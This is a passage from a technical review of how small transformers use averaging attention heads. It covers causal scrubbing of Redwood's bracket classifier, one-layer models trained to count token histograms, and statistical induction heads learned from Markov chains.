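| High-level claim, with separate horizon results based on corrected attention weights | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Full account: encoded share and corrected horizon results together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

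Adding the check on the first bracket raised the score from 88% to 93% and lowered the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. The researchers point out that they could not have seen from the original 88% that the claim was slightly wrong. Strings with equal counts usually pass the combined test too, so a mistake about which test the heads use lowers the score only a little.

The 93% claim doesn't specify how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the count result. When the researchers added that this result comes from head 0.0's output at position 1, together with the information that the first bracket is open, the score fell to 88%. As a control, they replaced head 0.0's output in these paths with its output on a random string, and this still recovered 84%.

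These figures understate the role of head 0.0, because the control leaves head 2.1's horizon result and the information about the first bracket intact. These are enough to rule out most unbalanced random strings, so the score would be high even if the count result were useless. It is fairer to compare the control's 84% with the 93% from the claim that leaves the source open. Specifying head 0.0 recovers four of those nine points, which is probably not noise, since the standard errors of the high-level scores are about one percentage point. Head 0.0 therefore contributes to the count result through these paths, but more than half of the difference remains unexplained. One possible reason is that head 1.1 detects some horizon failures and writes them to position 1, where head 2.0 reads them. The researchers had some early evidence for this.

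They also tested whether the head encodes the share in the way the value vectors suggest. They split its output at position 1 into the vector predicted from p₁ and a remainder, and replaced the remainder with remainders from random strings. The score stayed at 88%, so the useful information seems to be in the predicted part. This is good evidence for how the head represents the share, but it adds little to the evidence that the head computes the right share for each string, because an error in the share would already have lowered the score in the previous test.

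### Correcting the even attention pattern

The horizon test did worse, scoring 77%, partly because its swaps are very demanding. Head 2.1 receives each position's vector from a different string, with up to 40 strings in all, and a single vector with an "unbalanced" signal can change the prediction. The loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61.

Another cause was the assumption that head 0.0 attends only to its own position and later ones. In fact, it also gives some weight to earlier positions. Suppose the head gives a total weight of *b* to the earlier brackets, spread evenly, and the rest to the later ones (including its own position). The share it measures is then

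p_adj = b × (share open among earlier brackets) + (1 − b) × (share open among later brackets)

The researchers estimated *b* from the attention pattern for every position and string length. Position 1 has no earlier brackets, so *b* is zero there and the equal-count test doesn't change.

The correction can change the result of the horizon test. In the string )))))( the plain share at the last position is 1, which fails. If the head gave 60% of its weight to the five earlier brackets (an illustrative figure), the corrected share would be 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which passes. Head 2.1 often misses strings like this one, which end in an open bracket but contain many more close brackets. The model still classifies them correctly because they fail the equal-count test.

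More generally, the correction never causes a mistake in a string with equal counts. If such a string has *n* brackets, the corrected share at position *i* differs from 0.5 by

p_adj − 0.5 = ((i − 1)/n − b) × (later share − earlier share)

Every later bracket gets more weight than any earlier one, so *b* is smaller than (i − 1)/n and the first factor is positive (except at position 1, where both shares equal p₁). The corrected share therefore exceeds 0.5 exactly when the later part has a higher share of open brackets than the earlier part. Since the whole string has a share of 0.5, this happens exactly when the later share is above 0.5. An uneven average thus gives the same final answer as an even one, so making the pattern perfectly flat during training would not have improved the answers.

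With the corrected shares, the score rose from 77% to 84%. The improvement came mainly from positions that pass the plain horizon test but fail the corrected one, which happens because open brackets earlier in the string raise the measured share. Under the plain explanation, the researchers could swap vectors from these positions into balanced strings, and these swaps caused wrong predictions.

The seven-point gain isn't conclusive, however, because the researchers got the same gain from a change they consider unjustified. They kept the plain shares but took the outputs of the first attention layer and of the two MLPs at each position from three different strings. This diluted stray "unbalanced" signals and raised the score to 84% without making the explanation more accurate. The measured attention pattern is better evidence for the corrected shares, and so is head 2.1's effect on the predictions,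 which follows a string's highest corrected share much more closely than its highest plain share.

The full account scored 72%. Its loss was 1.22, almost exactly the sum of the losses for its two halves (0.53 and 0.68).

### Worse than a constant guess

After publication, one of the researchers pointed out that a model which ignores its input and always predicts a 26% chance of "balanced" has a loss of 0.573, less than half the loss of the full account. On the loss-recovered scale, this constant guess would score about 87%, higher than the full account and both versions of the separate horizon results, and almost as high as the 88% for the claims about head 0.0.

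The researchers still thought the explanation was meaningful. The scrubbed model is as confident as the original, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss, whereas the constant guess is never confident enough to incur a large loss on any string. They expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess, though they didn't report trying it. Accuracy also supports the explanation, since the full account gets 82% of the strings right and always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%. A colleague objected that nobody else should be expected to care about numbers worse than a constant guess without much more justification.

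The full account clearly preserves some information about which strings are balanced, but a score of 72% gives the impression that it explains most of the model's performance, when its accuracy is only eight points above that of a constant answer. One of the authors later admitted they didn't really know what such scores mean. In the same comment, which cited scores of around 20% and 50% for the two test cases, the author said they would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%.

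### How a wrong explanation can pass

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small hand-built programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and they scored all 24 possible orders as explanations of it. The correct order had a loss of zero, and the loss generally grew as more of the proposed order was wrong.

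In other tests, false explanations got perfect scores. One program added up a list whose last entry was either +1 or −1, and then added 2 by mistake, so its answer was always off by 2. The false explanation was that the last entry doesn't matter. Swapping that entry with one from another list changes nothing half the time, reduces the error to 0 a quarter of the time, and increases it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs, where such cancellation would be visible. The bracket classifier is fairly safe from this problem, since a model with almost no loss has almost no room to improve on any string.

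Causal scrubbing has another weakness that matters more for averaging heads. It allows a swap only between inputs that agree exactly on the proposed feature, which is awkward for a continuous quantity such as a mean. Head 0.0 should produce nearly the same output for two strings with open shares of 0.50 and 0.51, but an explanation based on the exact share would not allow a swap between them. The bracket explanation mostly avoids this problem by using yes-or-no results.

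Those results don't show whether head 0.0 computes a share or a count. Suppose the head instead computed the number of open brackets minus the number of close brackets. Testing whether this difference is zero gives the same result as testing whether the share is 0.5, so both explanations would allow the same swaps and receive the same score. Scheurer and colleagues give a similar example, in which the method can't distinguish checking whether x is greater than y from checking whether 1/x is less than 1/y. The evidence that head 0.0 computes a share comes from its attention weights and value vectors, with some support from the test that split its output.

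Redwood Research suggested adding to the procedure an adversary that can make an explanation more specific in whatever way changes its score the most. In the bracket classifier, the adversary could require all the parts of a vector to come from the same string, and the unjustified gain from 77% to 84% would disappear. Nobody had a complete version of this procedure at the time.

It would also be useful to predict inputs on which the model fails, as Gao and colleagues did. The Redwood researchers thought a more exact description of head 0.0's uneven attention might help predict such inputs for their classifier, but left this for future work. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later recommended judging work on model internals by its performance on practical tasks instead of by measures like loss recovered. He considered the negative results the main contribution of *Causal Scrubbing*,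 and they helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability a few months later.

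## One-layer transformers trained on the histogram task

The histogram task requires a count at every position, whereas the bracket classifier only had to tell whether a share was above one half. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Freya Behrens, Luca Biggio and Lenka Zdeborová trained almost 6,000 one-layer models on the task, varying the attention mechanism and the size of the network. They found two strategies, relation-based counting and inventory-based counting. In relation-based counting, attention compares tokens with one another, and a very small MLP can read off the count. In inventory-based counting, attention blends all the tokens in nearly equal parts, and the MLP needs about one neuron per token type to pick out the right share. Whether a model can use relation-based counting depends on seemingly minor choices, such as adding a BOS token.

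### Six ways to mix ten tokens

Each sequence has ten tokens from an alphabet of 32 types. For the shorter sequence A B D D B B, the correct output is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. Drawing every token at random would have made about three quarters of the correct answers 1, so the researchers first drew the sizes of the groups of identical tokens and then assigned a type to each group. This made the counts nearly evenly distributed.

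The model gives each token type a learned embedding vector of width *d*. A single head adds a mixture of all the embeddings in the sequence to the vector at each position. An MLP with *p* hidden neurons turns the result into one score per possible count, and the model outputs the count with the highest score. The model has no positional encodings because order doesn't matter for this task. It also has no causal mask, so every position receives information from the whole sequence.

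The model uses one of three kinds of mixing, each with or without a softmax, which gives six variants. In fixed mixing, the model learns a 10 × 10 table of weights and uses it for every input. In dot-product mixing, the weights depend on comparisons between tokens, as in ordinary attention. The third kind is dot-product mixing with a BOS token at the start of the sequence. Without a softmax, the weights need not sum to one, so the head can add vectors instead of averaging them.

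Behrens and colleagues worked out by hand how few hidden neurons each variant needs if *d* is at least 32, so that every type can have a direction of its own:

| Mixing | BOS | Softmax | Strategy | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | no | with or without | inventory-based | 32 |
| Dot-product | no | without | relation-based | 1 |
| Dot-product | no | with | inventory-based | 32 |
| Dot-product | yes | with or without | relation-based | 1 |

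They then trained every variant with 14 values each of *d* and *p*, from 1 to 128, and five runs per combination. The results largely matched the table. Models with BOS came close to 100% accuracy whenever *d* was above 32, even with one hidden neuron, and dot-product mixing without softmax or BOS did about as well. Dot-product mixing with softmax but without BOS approached 100% only when both *d* and *p* reached the size of the alphabet.

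### Relation-based counting

Relation-based counting resembles selector width in RASP, where each token attends to its own copies and to BOS. The simplest version has no softmax. In an example with a three-letter alphabet, A, B and D, the letter embeddings are orthogonal unit vectors and the BOS embedding is their sum. The dot product is then 1 for two identical letters, 0 for two different letters, and 1 for BOS and any letter.

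In the sequence A B D D B B, the head at a B position adds up one BOS vector and three B vectors, and the residual stream adds the position's own B vector. A single hidden neuron measures this sum along the BOS direction. BOS contributes 3, the three Bs together contribute 3, and the position's own vector contributes 1, for a total of 7. The total is 6 at a D and 5 at the A, so each additional copy of a token raises it by one.

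Without softmax, the model doesn't need a BOS token. Suppose every embedding also contains the same vector, which raises the dot products to 6 for identical tokens and 5 for different ones. The neuron reads this shared direction, along which every token has a component of 1, so it receives 3 × 6 + 3 × 5 + 1 = 34 at a B, 33 at a D and 32 at the A. This head adds, whereas RASP heads average, so a RASP program with a single head would need a BOS token for this task.

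With softmax, the weight on BOS carries the count. Suppose that BOS and each matching token get equal weights, and that each of the other tokens gets *r* times as much. In a sequence of *n* tokens, at a token that occurs *c* times,

weight on BOS = 1 / (1 + c + (n − c)r)

| Token in A B D D B B | Count | BOS weight if r = 0 | BOS weight if r = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.500 | 0.260 |
| D | 2 | 0.333 | 0.224 |
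| B | 3 | 0.250 | 0.196 |

The value 0.37 results from scores of 1 for matching tokens and 0 for the rest. In a RASP program, weight on unselected tokens causes errors. But here every sequence has the same length, so the leftover weight depends only on *c*, and the BOS weight still identifies the count. The head can therefore attend to the whole sequence without losing information about the count.

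Behrens and colleagues examined their best model with softmax, BOS and two hidden neurons, which had a width of 45 and an accuracy of 99.9%. The weight on BOS did vary with the count, but tokens gave less weight to their own copies than to other tokens, the reverse of the expected pattern. In the formula, this corresponds to an *r* above 1, so the BOS weight should rise with the count instead of falling. A rising weight works equally well, but someone who looked only at the attention plot might conclude that the head ignores the tokens it counts.

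To find out what the MLP responds to, the researchers fed it artificial vectors of the form

α × BOS + (1 − α) × D + B

The last term stands for the position's own token. The predicted count changed with α but didn't depend on which letters replaced B and D. This is direct evidence that the MLP uses the BOS weight and not the identity of the tokens. The evidence comes from one model, which the researchers chose for its accuracy. They didn't swap activations between sequences in the complete network, as causal scrubbing would.

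### Why softmax attention needs the BOS token

Without a BOS token, this strategy doesn't work with softmax, because a direction that all tokens share always has weight one in an average. A BOS token avoids the problem because it has its own direction and the model doesn't have to count it.

This argument, which Behrens and colleagues give, covers only directions that all tokens share. It can be extended to any single hidden neuron. Let τₜ be the neuron's reading of the embedding of type *t*. At a token of type *x*, the neuron receives

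z = τₓ + (weighted mean of τ over the whole sequence)

If the sequence contains only *x*, then z = 2τₓ, and the correct answer is *n*. Each output score is a linear function of the neuron's activation, so the values of *z* that give the answer *n* form an interval. This interval must include 2τₜ for every type *t*. In any other sequence, *z* lies between the smallest and largest of these values, because a mean can't fall outside the range of the numbers it averages. A model that gets all the single-type sequences right would therefore answer *n* for every sequence. With BOS, *z* can leave the interval, because the neuron's value for BOS can lie outside that range.

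The trained models of this kind still compared tokens and gave identical tokens more weight than different ones, but they needed a larger MLP to use the result. Inventory-based counting may also explain why Weiss and colleagues' single-head models without BOS got most of the counts right, although the RASP program needs two heads. It would let one head do most of the counting, but nobody has checked those models for it.

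### Inventory-based counting

Inventory-based counting works with perfectly uniform attention, so the head is an averaging head in the strict sense. With one-hot embeddings, the mean over A B D D B B is (1/6, 3/6, 2/6), and the residual stream adds 1 to the coordinate of the position's own token. The MLP has one hidden neuron for each type. It reads that type's coordinate, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero:

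| Token | Count | Vector before the MLP (A, B, D) | Hidden neurons (A, B, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (7/6, 3/6, 2/6) | (1/6, 0, 0) |
| D | 2 | (1/6, 3/6, 8/6) | (0, 0, 2/6) |
| B | 3 | (1/6, 9/6, 2/6) | (0, 3/6, 0) |

A share is never greater than 1, so subtracting 1 makes every neuron output zero except the one for the position's own token. That neuron's value is the token's share, and multiplying it by the length gives the count. The model can treat shares as counts because the length never changes. With fixed mixing, it couldn't process a sequence of another length, since its table of weights has only ten rows and ten columns.

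Dot-product mixing with softmax can use the same MLP, although identical tokens get extra weight. The active neuron's value is c / (c + (n − c)r), where *c* is the token's count, *n* is the sequence length and *r* is the weight on a different token relative to an identical one. With *r* = 0.37, this is 0.35 at the A, 0.58 at a D and 0.73 at a B, so the output layer only has to place its boundaries between answers differently. If *r* were zero, the head would attend only to identical tokens and the value would be 1 for every count, so the head has to remain diffuse to preserve the count.

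Behrens and colleagues inspected one trained model of each kind. The model with fixed mixing and softmax (*p* = *d* = 64) had an accuracy of 100%. Each position gave about 0.16 of its weight to itself and about 0.09 to each of the others, for an effective number of about 9.6 tokens out of ten. The dot-product model (*p* = *d* = 32) had an accuracy of 99.47%.

They tested both MLPs with artificial mixtures of B, C and D whose coefficients added up to 1. To each mixture they added one more copy of B, C or D, which replaced the vector that the residual stream normally supplies. The predicted count depended strongly on the coefficient of the added letter and only weakly on the other two. When they changed the added letter, the MLP responded to a different coefficient of the same mixture. An MLP that contains an inventory of the alphabet should behave this way, but a relation-based MLP would not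 be expected to.

The correspondence with the construction is only approximate, because in the construction the other two coefficients would have no effect. In some trained models with fixed mixing, several hidden neurons also seemed to share the information about a single count, so assigning one neuron to each type is a simplification.

It is also unclear which strategy a model uses when it has room for both. When the researchers increased *p* from 1 to 32, the best accuracy of dot-product mixing without softmax fell from 100% to 99%. They then decomposed the MLP's input weights to see how many directions the MLP reads strongly. In models that can only use the inventory, the 32 strongest directions, one for each type, stood out from the rest. In models capable of both strategies, one direction was often much stronger than the others, as relation-based counting would require, but strength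 still dropped slightly after the 32nd. These models may combine the two strategies, but the researchers left the question open.

### One hidden neuron and many outputs

Reading a count from the BOS weight involves a reciprocal, as in selector width, and one hidden neuron can't compute a reciprocal. It doesn't need to, because the model only chooses among a limited number of answers. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, describe a readout that shows how this works. Let s꜀ be the BOS weight that belongs to count *c*, and let *x* be the observed weight. The output layer gives each count the score

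score of c = 2s꜀x − s꜀²

This equals *x*² − (*x* − s꜀)², so the count whose BOS weight is closest to *x* gets the highest score. Each score is linear in *x*, so a single neuron that passes on *x* is enough. If *x* is 1/3, the counts 1, 2 and 3 in the sharp case get scores of 0.083, 0.111 and 0.104, and the model outputs 2.

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. It studies a task in which the model reports how often the last token occurs in the sequence. In its CountAttend construction, the last token attends to its copies, and a positional encoding marks the last token's own position, which takes over the role of BOS with a weight of 1/*c*. The paper proves that the MLP in this construction needs a number of neurons proportional to the sequence length. The model outputs a number, so the MLP has to approximate the curve 1/*x* with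 straight pieces, and each piece can cover only a few counts.

The two results are compatible because the models in *Counting in Small Transformers* avoid the wide hidden layer by having one output per possible count, so the number of outputs grows with the length instead. Shaffy and colleagues compared this kind of output with a single numerical output in a model with one head and no MLP that counts the spaces in a text. A softmax model that outputs a single number needs larger weights as the maximum length increases, since the number must round to the right count. A model with one output per count can keep its weights small, but the margin between its highest output and the next highest shrinks. In trained models, this margin fell from about 10⁻³ for texts of up to 100 characters to 10⁻⁶ for texts of up to 1,000.

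Softmax causes this difficulty. Without it, each space adds the same vector, and Shaffy and colleagues prove that a readout with fixed weights can then count exactly at any length. Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) had reached a similar conclusion by experiment in *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*. Their small model learned to count beyond its training lengths only after they removed both softmax and layer normalisation, which standard transformers use to rescale each vector to a fixed length.

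The models of Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová have no layer normalisation, so they can't show its effect. Shaffy and colleagues find that it can help. Rescaling a vector after attention seems to destroy the count, which affects the vector's length. But it also cancels the division in the softmax, since dividing a vector by a number doesn't change its direction. The direction that remains is that of

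(fixed part from the boundary token) + (number of spaces) × (part from one space)

and it turns steadily towards the second part as the number of spaces grows. If the model can also learn to stretch the normalised vector, the weights needed for a maximum length *L* grow like L^(3/4), compared with *L* without normalisation. If it can't, they grow like L^(3/2). Training reproduced the predicted rates without normalisation and without learned stretching, but not the most favourable rate. There, the optimiser often failed at lengths for which a solution provably exists.

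### Fewer dimensions than token types

All the constructions so far give every token type its own direction, which is impossible if *d* is smaller than the number of types, as it normally is in language models. GPT-2 small, for example, has about 50,000 token types and a width of 768.

Embeddings then have to overlap, and each token adds a little to the readings for other types. Suppose that every pair of embeddings in A B D D B B has a dot product of 0.2. With uniform mixing, the reading for B corresponds to a count of 3 + 3 × 0.2 = 3.6, which is closer to 4 than to 3. Counts are whole numbers, however, so smaller overlaps do no harm. If no overlap exceeds μ in size, the reading for a token that occurs *c* times in *n* lies between c − (n − c)μ and c + (n − c)μ. The ranges for *c* and *c* + 1 stay apart if

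μ < 1 / (2(n − c) − 1)

The strictest case is *c* = 1, which requires μ < 1/(2n − 3). For ten tokens, that is 1/17, or about 0.059.

A result from coding theory, the Welch bound, says how small the largest overlap among *m* vectors in *d* dimensions can possibly be:

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

Combining the two conditions gives the smallest width at which the construction could work. For 32 types and ten tokens, the results are very different for different kinds of mixing:

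| Mixing | Hidden neurons | Largest overlap allowed | Smallest width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 32 | 0.059 | 29 |
| Dot-product without softmax | 1 | 0.059 | 30 |
| Dot-product without softmax | 32 | 0.333 | 8 |
| Dot-product with softmax and BOS | 1 | anything below 1 | 8 |

(*Counting in Small Transformers* gives 7 for the last two rows, but its formulas yield 8.)

Dot-product mixing with 32 neurons tolerates more overlap because the overlap is squared, appearing in both the attention weight and the neuron's reading. An overlap of 0.2 becomes an error of 0.04 per token, and the reading for B is 3.12 instead of 3.6. These errors are always positive, so they can only raise the count. Consistent with this, trained models with dot-product mixing, no softmax and 32 neurons tended to overcount when *d* was small.

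The widths in the first three rows assume embeddings that reach the Welch bound, and such sets of vectors don't exist for every combination of *m* and *d*. Behrens and colleagues couldn't find suitable sets for widths of 29 and 30. For the third row, they built a working model with a width of 12, where the largest overlap was 0.299.

Softmax can suppress the overlaps almost completely. If the model multiplies all its attention scores by a factor κ, a token whose embedding has an overlap *o* with the current token's gets e^(−κ(1 − o)) times the weight of an identical token. The construction in the last row numbers the token types and uses each number's binary digits, rescaled to length 1, as the embedding. The closest pair among 32 types, 11111 and 11110, has an overlap of about 0.89. For nine such neighbours together to get less weight than one identical token, κ has to be about 21.

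In principle, four dimensions are enough for any number of types, but the embeddings are then so close together that κ would have to be about 4,800 for 33 types. The researchers built such a model by hand, but none of their training runs produced one. They suspect the numerical precision it needs makes it hard to learn. The smallest widths at which trained models succeeded were close to the value in the last row.

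The paper states the same width for softmax with 32 neurons and no BOS token, but it proves this only by analogy with the BOS case, and the analogy is doubtful. Sharper attention removes the noise in both cases, but it preserves the count only with BOS, in the weight on the BOS token. Without BOS, a head that attends only to identical tokens returns the same vector however many there are.

Training also adapts the embeddings to the available space. Models with *d* below 32 were less accurate with fixed random embeddings than with learned ones, especially models with softmax and BOS.

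### Is there a threshold at the vocabulary size?

Yehudai and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion about width, though their evidence supports a weaker claim than the one they make. They describe a sharp transition where *d* equals the vocabulary size *m*, and say that exact counting becomes practically unlearnable below it.

Uniform attention gives a perfect histogram when the embedding width *d* is at least the vocabulary size *m*, and an MLP with *d* neurons can pick out the right entry. If *m* is at least twice *d*, some pair of embeddings must overlap by at least 1/√(2d − 1), which is 0.18 for a width of 16. In a sequence of 100 tokens split evenly between the two overlapping types, the count would be off by about nine. This error grows with sequence length, so the histogram solution fails here. CountAttend, from the same paper, needs a width of only about log *m*, which agrees with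 the binary construction above.

Their theorem about deeper networks doesn't single out d = m either. It says that for some sequence of N + 1 tokens, the counting error is at least

N/2 − KR / (m^(1/d) − 1)

where *R* is the maximum length of the embeddings and *K* limits how much the network can amplify small differences between inputs. For 512 types, a width of 64 and embeddings of length 1, the second term reaches 50 when *K* is about 5. A network with more amplification than that could count 100 tokens without violating the theorem. The bound gets tighter as *m* grows, but only slowly unless *d* is comparable to log *m*.

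A harder task, reporting how often the most frequent token occurs, does require more capacity. If neither half of the sequence contains a repeated token, the answer is 2 when the halves have a token in common and 1 otherwise. The head's output must therefore contain enough information about one half to compare it with any possible other half. Yehudai and colleagues prove that in a one-layer transformer, the product of width, number of heads and bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of *m* and the sequence length.

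In small transformers with widths of 16, 32 and 64, trained on vocabularies of 16 to 512 types, the error rose steadily as the vocabulary grew, but more slowly in wider models. Once the vocabulary was sufficiently larger than the width, the models did no better than guessing a constant. Adding layers and heads delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. The results show that crowded embeddings make counting harder to learn, but because the decline was steady, they are only weak evidence for a sharp threshold.

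The paper's tests of language models don't address the threshold. Yehudai and colleagues gave four small models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B) lists of 5 to 30 numbers and asked how often a given number occurred, with no intermediate reasoning. Llama and Gemma got much worse as the lists grew longer, while Qwen and Phi made smaller errors that also increased with length. Overlapping embeddings are an unlikely cause, because the lists contained at most eight different numbers and all four models have widths in the thousands. The researchers attribute the better results of Qwen and Phi to training on code, mathematics and synthetic data, but they didn't test this explanation. Each data point is also based on only ten lists.

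Behrens and colleagues got similar results with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The lists contained ten letters, animals or months, with 12 possible items in each category. Both models did better when the prompt named the item than when it gave the item's position in the list. When the prompt gave the position, they mostly answered 3. The models were rarely right when an item occurred more than five times. All six models in these two papers are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the results may not apply to current large ones.

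### Longer sequences, positions and causal masks

The two strategies are well established for sequences of ten tokens. They also fit the results for alphabets of 15 and 64 types, and adding a second layer hardly changed the overall pattern. Sequence length mattered more. Accuracy was only slightly lower with 15 tokens, but with 30 tokens and the same amount of training, it fell far below what the constructions achieve. Behrens and colleagues suspect that the larger number of possible inputs makes training harder.

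They never tested their models on sequence lengths absent from training. Yehudai and colleagues did, using models trained on sequences of 50 tokens, and the error rose sharply as soon as the sequences were longer than that.

Positional encodings don't determine which strategy a model learns. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, trained one-layer transformers with positional encodings on the histogram task with 15 types. They obtained two solutions by freezing different parts of the weights during training. Attention hardly depended on the input in one solution, as in fixed mixing, and varied with the tokens in the other. Both had a test accuracy close to 100%, so accuracy alone doesn't show which solution a model has learned.

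Language models, which write from left to right, may divide the work differently again. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau? (2025)* trained a two-layer transformer to read 16 tokens and then write their counts one after another. Only one attention pattern was clear in every run. When the model wrote the count for a token, the first-layer head attended mainly to that token's position in the input, so its attention was not diffuse. This would tell the model which token to count, and the counting would have to happen elsewhere in the network.

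## Small transformers that learn token frequencies from Markov chains

The models in *Counting in Small Transformers* had to output counts. An averaging head can also appear in a model trained only to predict the next token, the usual training task for language models. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to continue random sequences. The models first learned to predict from token frequencies, then switched to a better method.

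Each sequence comes from a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. The transition matrix lists these probabilities, with one row for each possible current token. The researchers drew a new matrix at random for every training sequence, so the model had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence instead of memorising them. Most of their chains had two or three token types, and the sequences were 100 tokens long.

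### Two ways to predict the next token

The unigram strategy predicts each token in proportion to its frequency so far. The bigram strategy considers only the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. The two can disagree, as in this sequence:

A B A A B A B A

Five of the eight tokens are As, so the unigram strategy favours another A. But the current token is an A, and B followed three of the four earlier As, so the bigram strategy favours B.

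With so few observations, the raw shares are a little too extreme. Every possible row of the transition matrix was equally likely in this experiment, and the best estimate then adds one imaginary observation for each token type:

probability of *j* after *i* = (cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

Here cᵢⱼ is the number of times *j* has followed *i*, Nᵢ is the number of times any token has followed *i*, and *k* is the number of token types.

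| Strategy | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unigram | 5/8 = 0.625 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Bigram, raw shares | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Bigram, best estimate | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |

The unigram strategy needs only one head. Uniform attention with an OV circuit that copies each token produces the frequency vector, here (5/8, 3/8), which the output layer can turn into a prediction. The conversion is not exact, because the final softmax takes log probabilities as input and the head outputs frequencies. Multiplying the frequencies by a constant works well if they are moderate. If the output layer doubles them, the softmax returns 0.62 and 0.38 in this example, but it would turn a frequency of 0.95 into 0.86.

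The bigram strategy needs a second layer because it has an extra matching step. In Edelman and colleagues' construction, a first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies it into an unused part of the residual stream. A second-layer head then compares the current token with these copies. At the final A, it attends evenly to the four positions right after an A (positions 2, 4, 5 and 7). These hold B, A, B and B, so the head outputs (1/4, 3/4).

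This second-layer head still averages, but the current token now determines which positions enter the mean. With three token types and 100 tokens, it would spread its attention over about 33 positions, so its plot would look diffuse. The researchers call this mechanism a statistical induction head because it measures how often each token came next instead of copying a single earlier continuation.

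Neither strategy has to recover a count from an average, since a prediction consists of shares. The imaginary observations create a small exception. One A in four continuations should give a probability of 0.33, and ten in forty should give 0.26, but the mean is 0.25 in both cases. The exception matters less as the sequence gets longer.

### Frequencies first, then pairs

The main experiments used transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. The loss fell quickly, stayed nearly flat for a long time, and then fell sharply to nearly the best possible value. With three token types, the second drop came after roughly 90,000 training sequences. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, although the plateau varied in length.

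On the plateau, the loss was about what the unigram strategy would achieve. Since a different method could have the same loss, Edelman and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with those of each strategy. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two token types is

KL = p_A ln(p_A / q_A) + p_B ln(p_B / q_B)

where *p* is the strategy's prediction and *q* is the model's. It is zero if the two agree. A model that predicted 0.625 and 0.375 in the example above would have a divergence of zero from the unigram strategy and 0.17 from the bigram strategy.

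At the start of training, the models were closest to a uniform guess. They soon moved close to the unigram strategy and stayed there throughout the plateau. During the second drop, they diverged less from the bigram strategy and more from the unigram strategy.

Early in training, both layers spread their attention almost evenly. By the end, each position in the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second layer attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, as in the construction. Models with a single layer never did noticeably better than the unigram level, even with eight times as much training. The construction predicts this, because a one-layer model has no earlier layer to store the previous tokens for the head to match.

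The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than for Redwood's bracket classifier. The KL divergence compares only predictions, and the researchers inspected the attention patterns without swapping activations or disabling heads. The failure of the one-layer models is some evidence, but it is better evidence about the bigram solution than about how the two-layer models computed frequencies.

We would expect the transformer to learn frequencies first because its attention is almost uniform before training, when its small random weights keep all the attention scores close to zero. To use the unigram strategy, it only has to learn to copy tokens and turn the result into a prediction. The bigram strategy requires two new attention patterns, and each is of little use without the other.

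### Why the frequency solution causes a delay

Edelman and colleagues found that the unigram solution hinders learning rather than serving as a useful intermediate step. They trained some models only on chains in which all three token types are equally common in the long run, so frequencies don't help with prediction. For other models, they added sequences in which each token is independent of the one before, so only frequencies help, and these sequences made up 25% of the mixture.

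Both groups saw the same number of sequences of the first kind, and the second group also saw the additional ones. The second group still took longer to learn the bigram solution, but its models generalised slightly better once they had converged.

In a simplified model that suggests a mechanism, one set of weights determines how far back the first layer looks, and another determines which stored tokens the second layer matches with the current one. If the second layer attends to everything equally, what the first layer has stored does not affect the output, so the first layer receives no training signal. The researchers prove that the first training step gives the second layer a mixture of uniform attention and correct matching. Only the matching part then pushes the first layer towards attending to the previous token.

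This explains why the layers have to learn in sequence, but it doesn't prove that frequencies cause the delay. In the proof's mixture of chains, almost all of the first step's signal comes from sequences where frequencies are informative, so those sequences also help to start the matching. A calculation in an earlier version by Edelman and colleagues, for chains with two equally common token types, fits the experiment better. In that case, the leading effect of the first step is to strengthen only the matching. The experiment is still the main evidence for the delay.

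Before the first layer learns to attend to the previous token, it starts to favour tokens one, three, five and so on places back, although only the nearest of these is useful. In a chain that tends to alternate between two types, tokens at these odd distances usually match the previous token, and in a chain that tends to repeat itself, all recent tokens do. They can therefore roughly substitute for the previous token in both kinds of chain, which is probably why they gain attention weight.

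The statistics of the task predict fairly well whether a unigram phase will appear. If all tokens are equally common in the long run, the models learn the bigram solution without a long plateau. With eight token types, the long-run shares are closer to equal than with three, and a unigram phase became visible only when sequences were 200 tokens long.

### When the model can memorise the chains

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* uses a new chain for every sequence, so it assumes an unlimited supply of data, as *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, drew all their training sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 chains with ten token types each. A model can then memorise the chains and use the context to identify the right one. This gives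 four possible algorithms:

| | Single-token frequencies | Token pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Inference (context only) | Predict by overall frequency | Predict by what followed the current token |
| Retrieval (memorised chains) | Find the chains whose long-run token shares fit the context | Find the chains whose transition probabilities fit the context |

Unigram retrieval gives an averaging head a second use. If fₛ is the share of token type *s* in the context and πₙ(s) is its long-run share in chain *n*, the fit of that chain to a context of *t* tokens is

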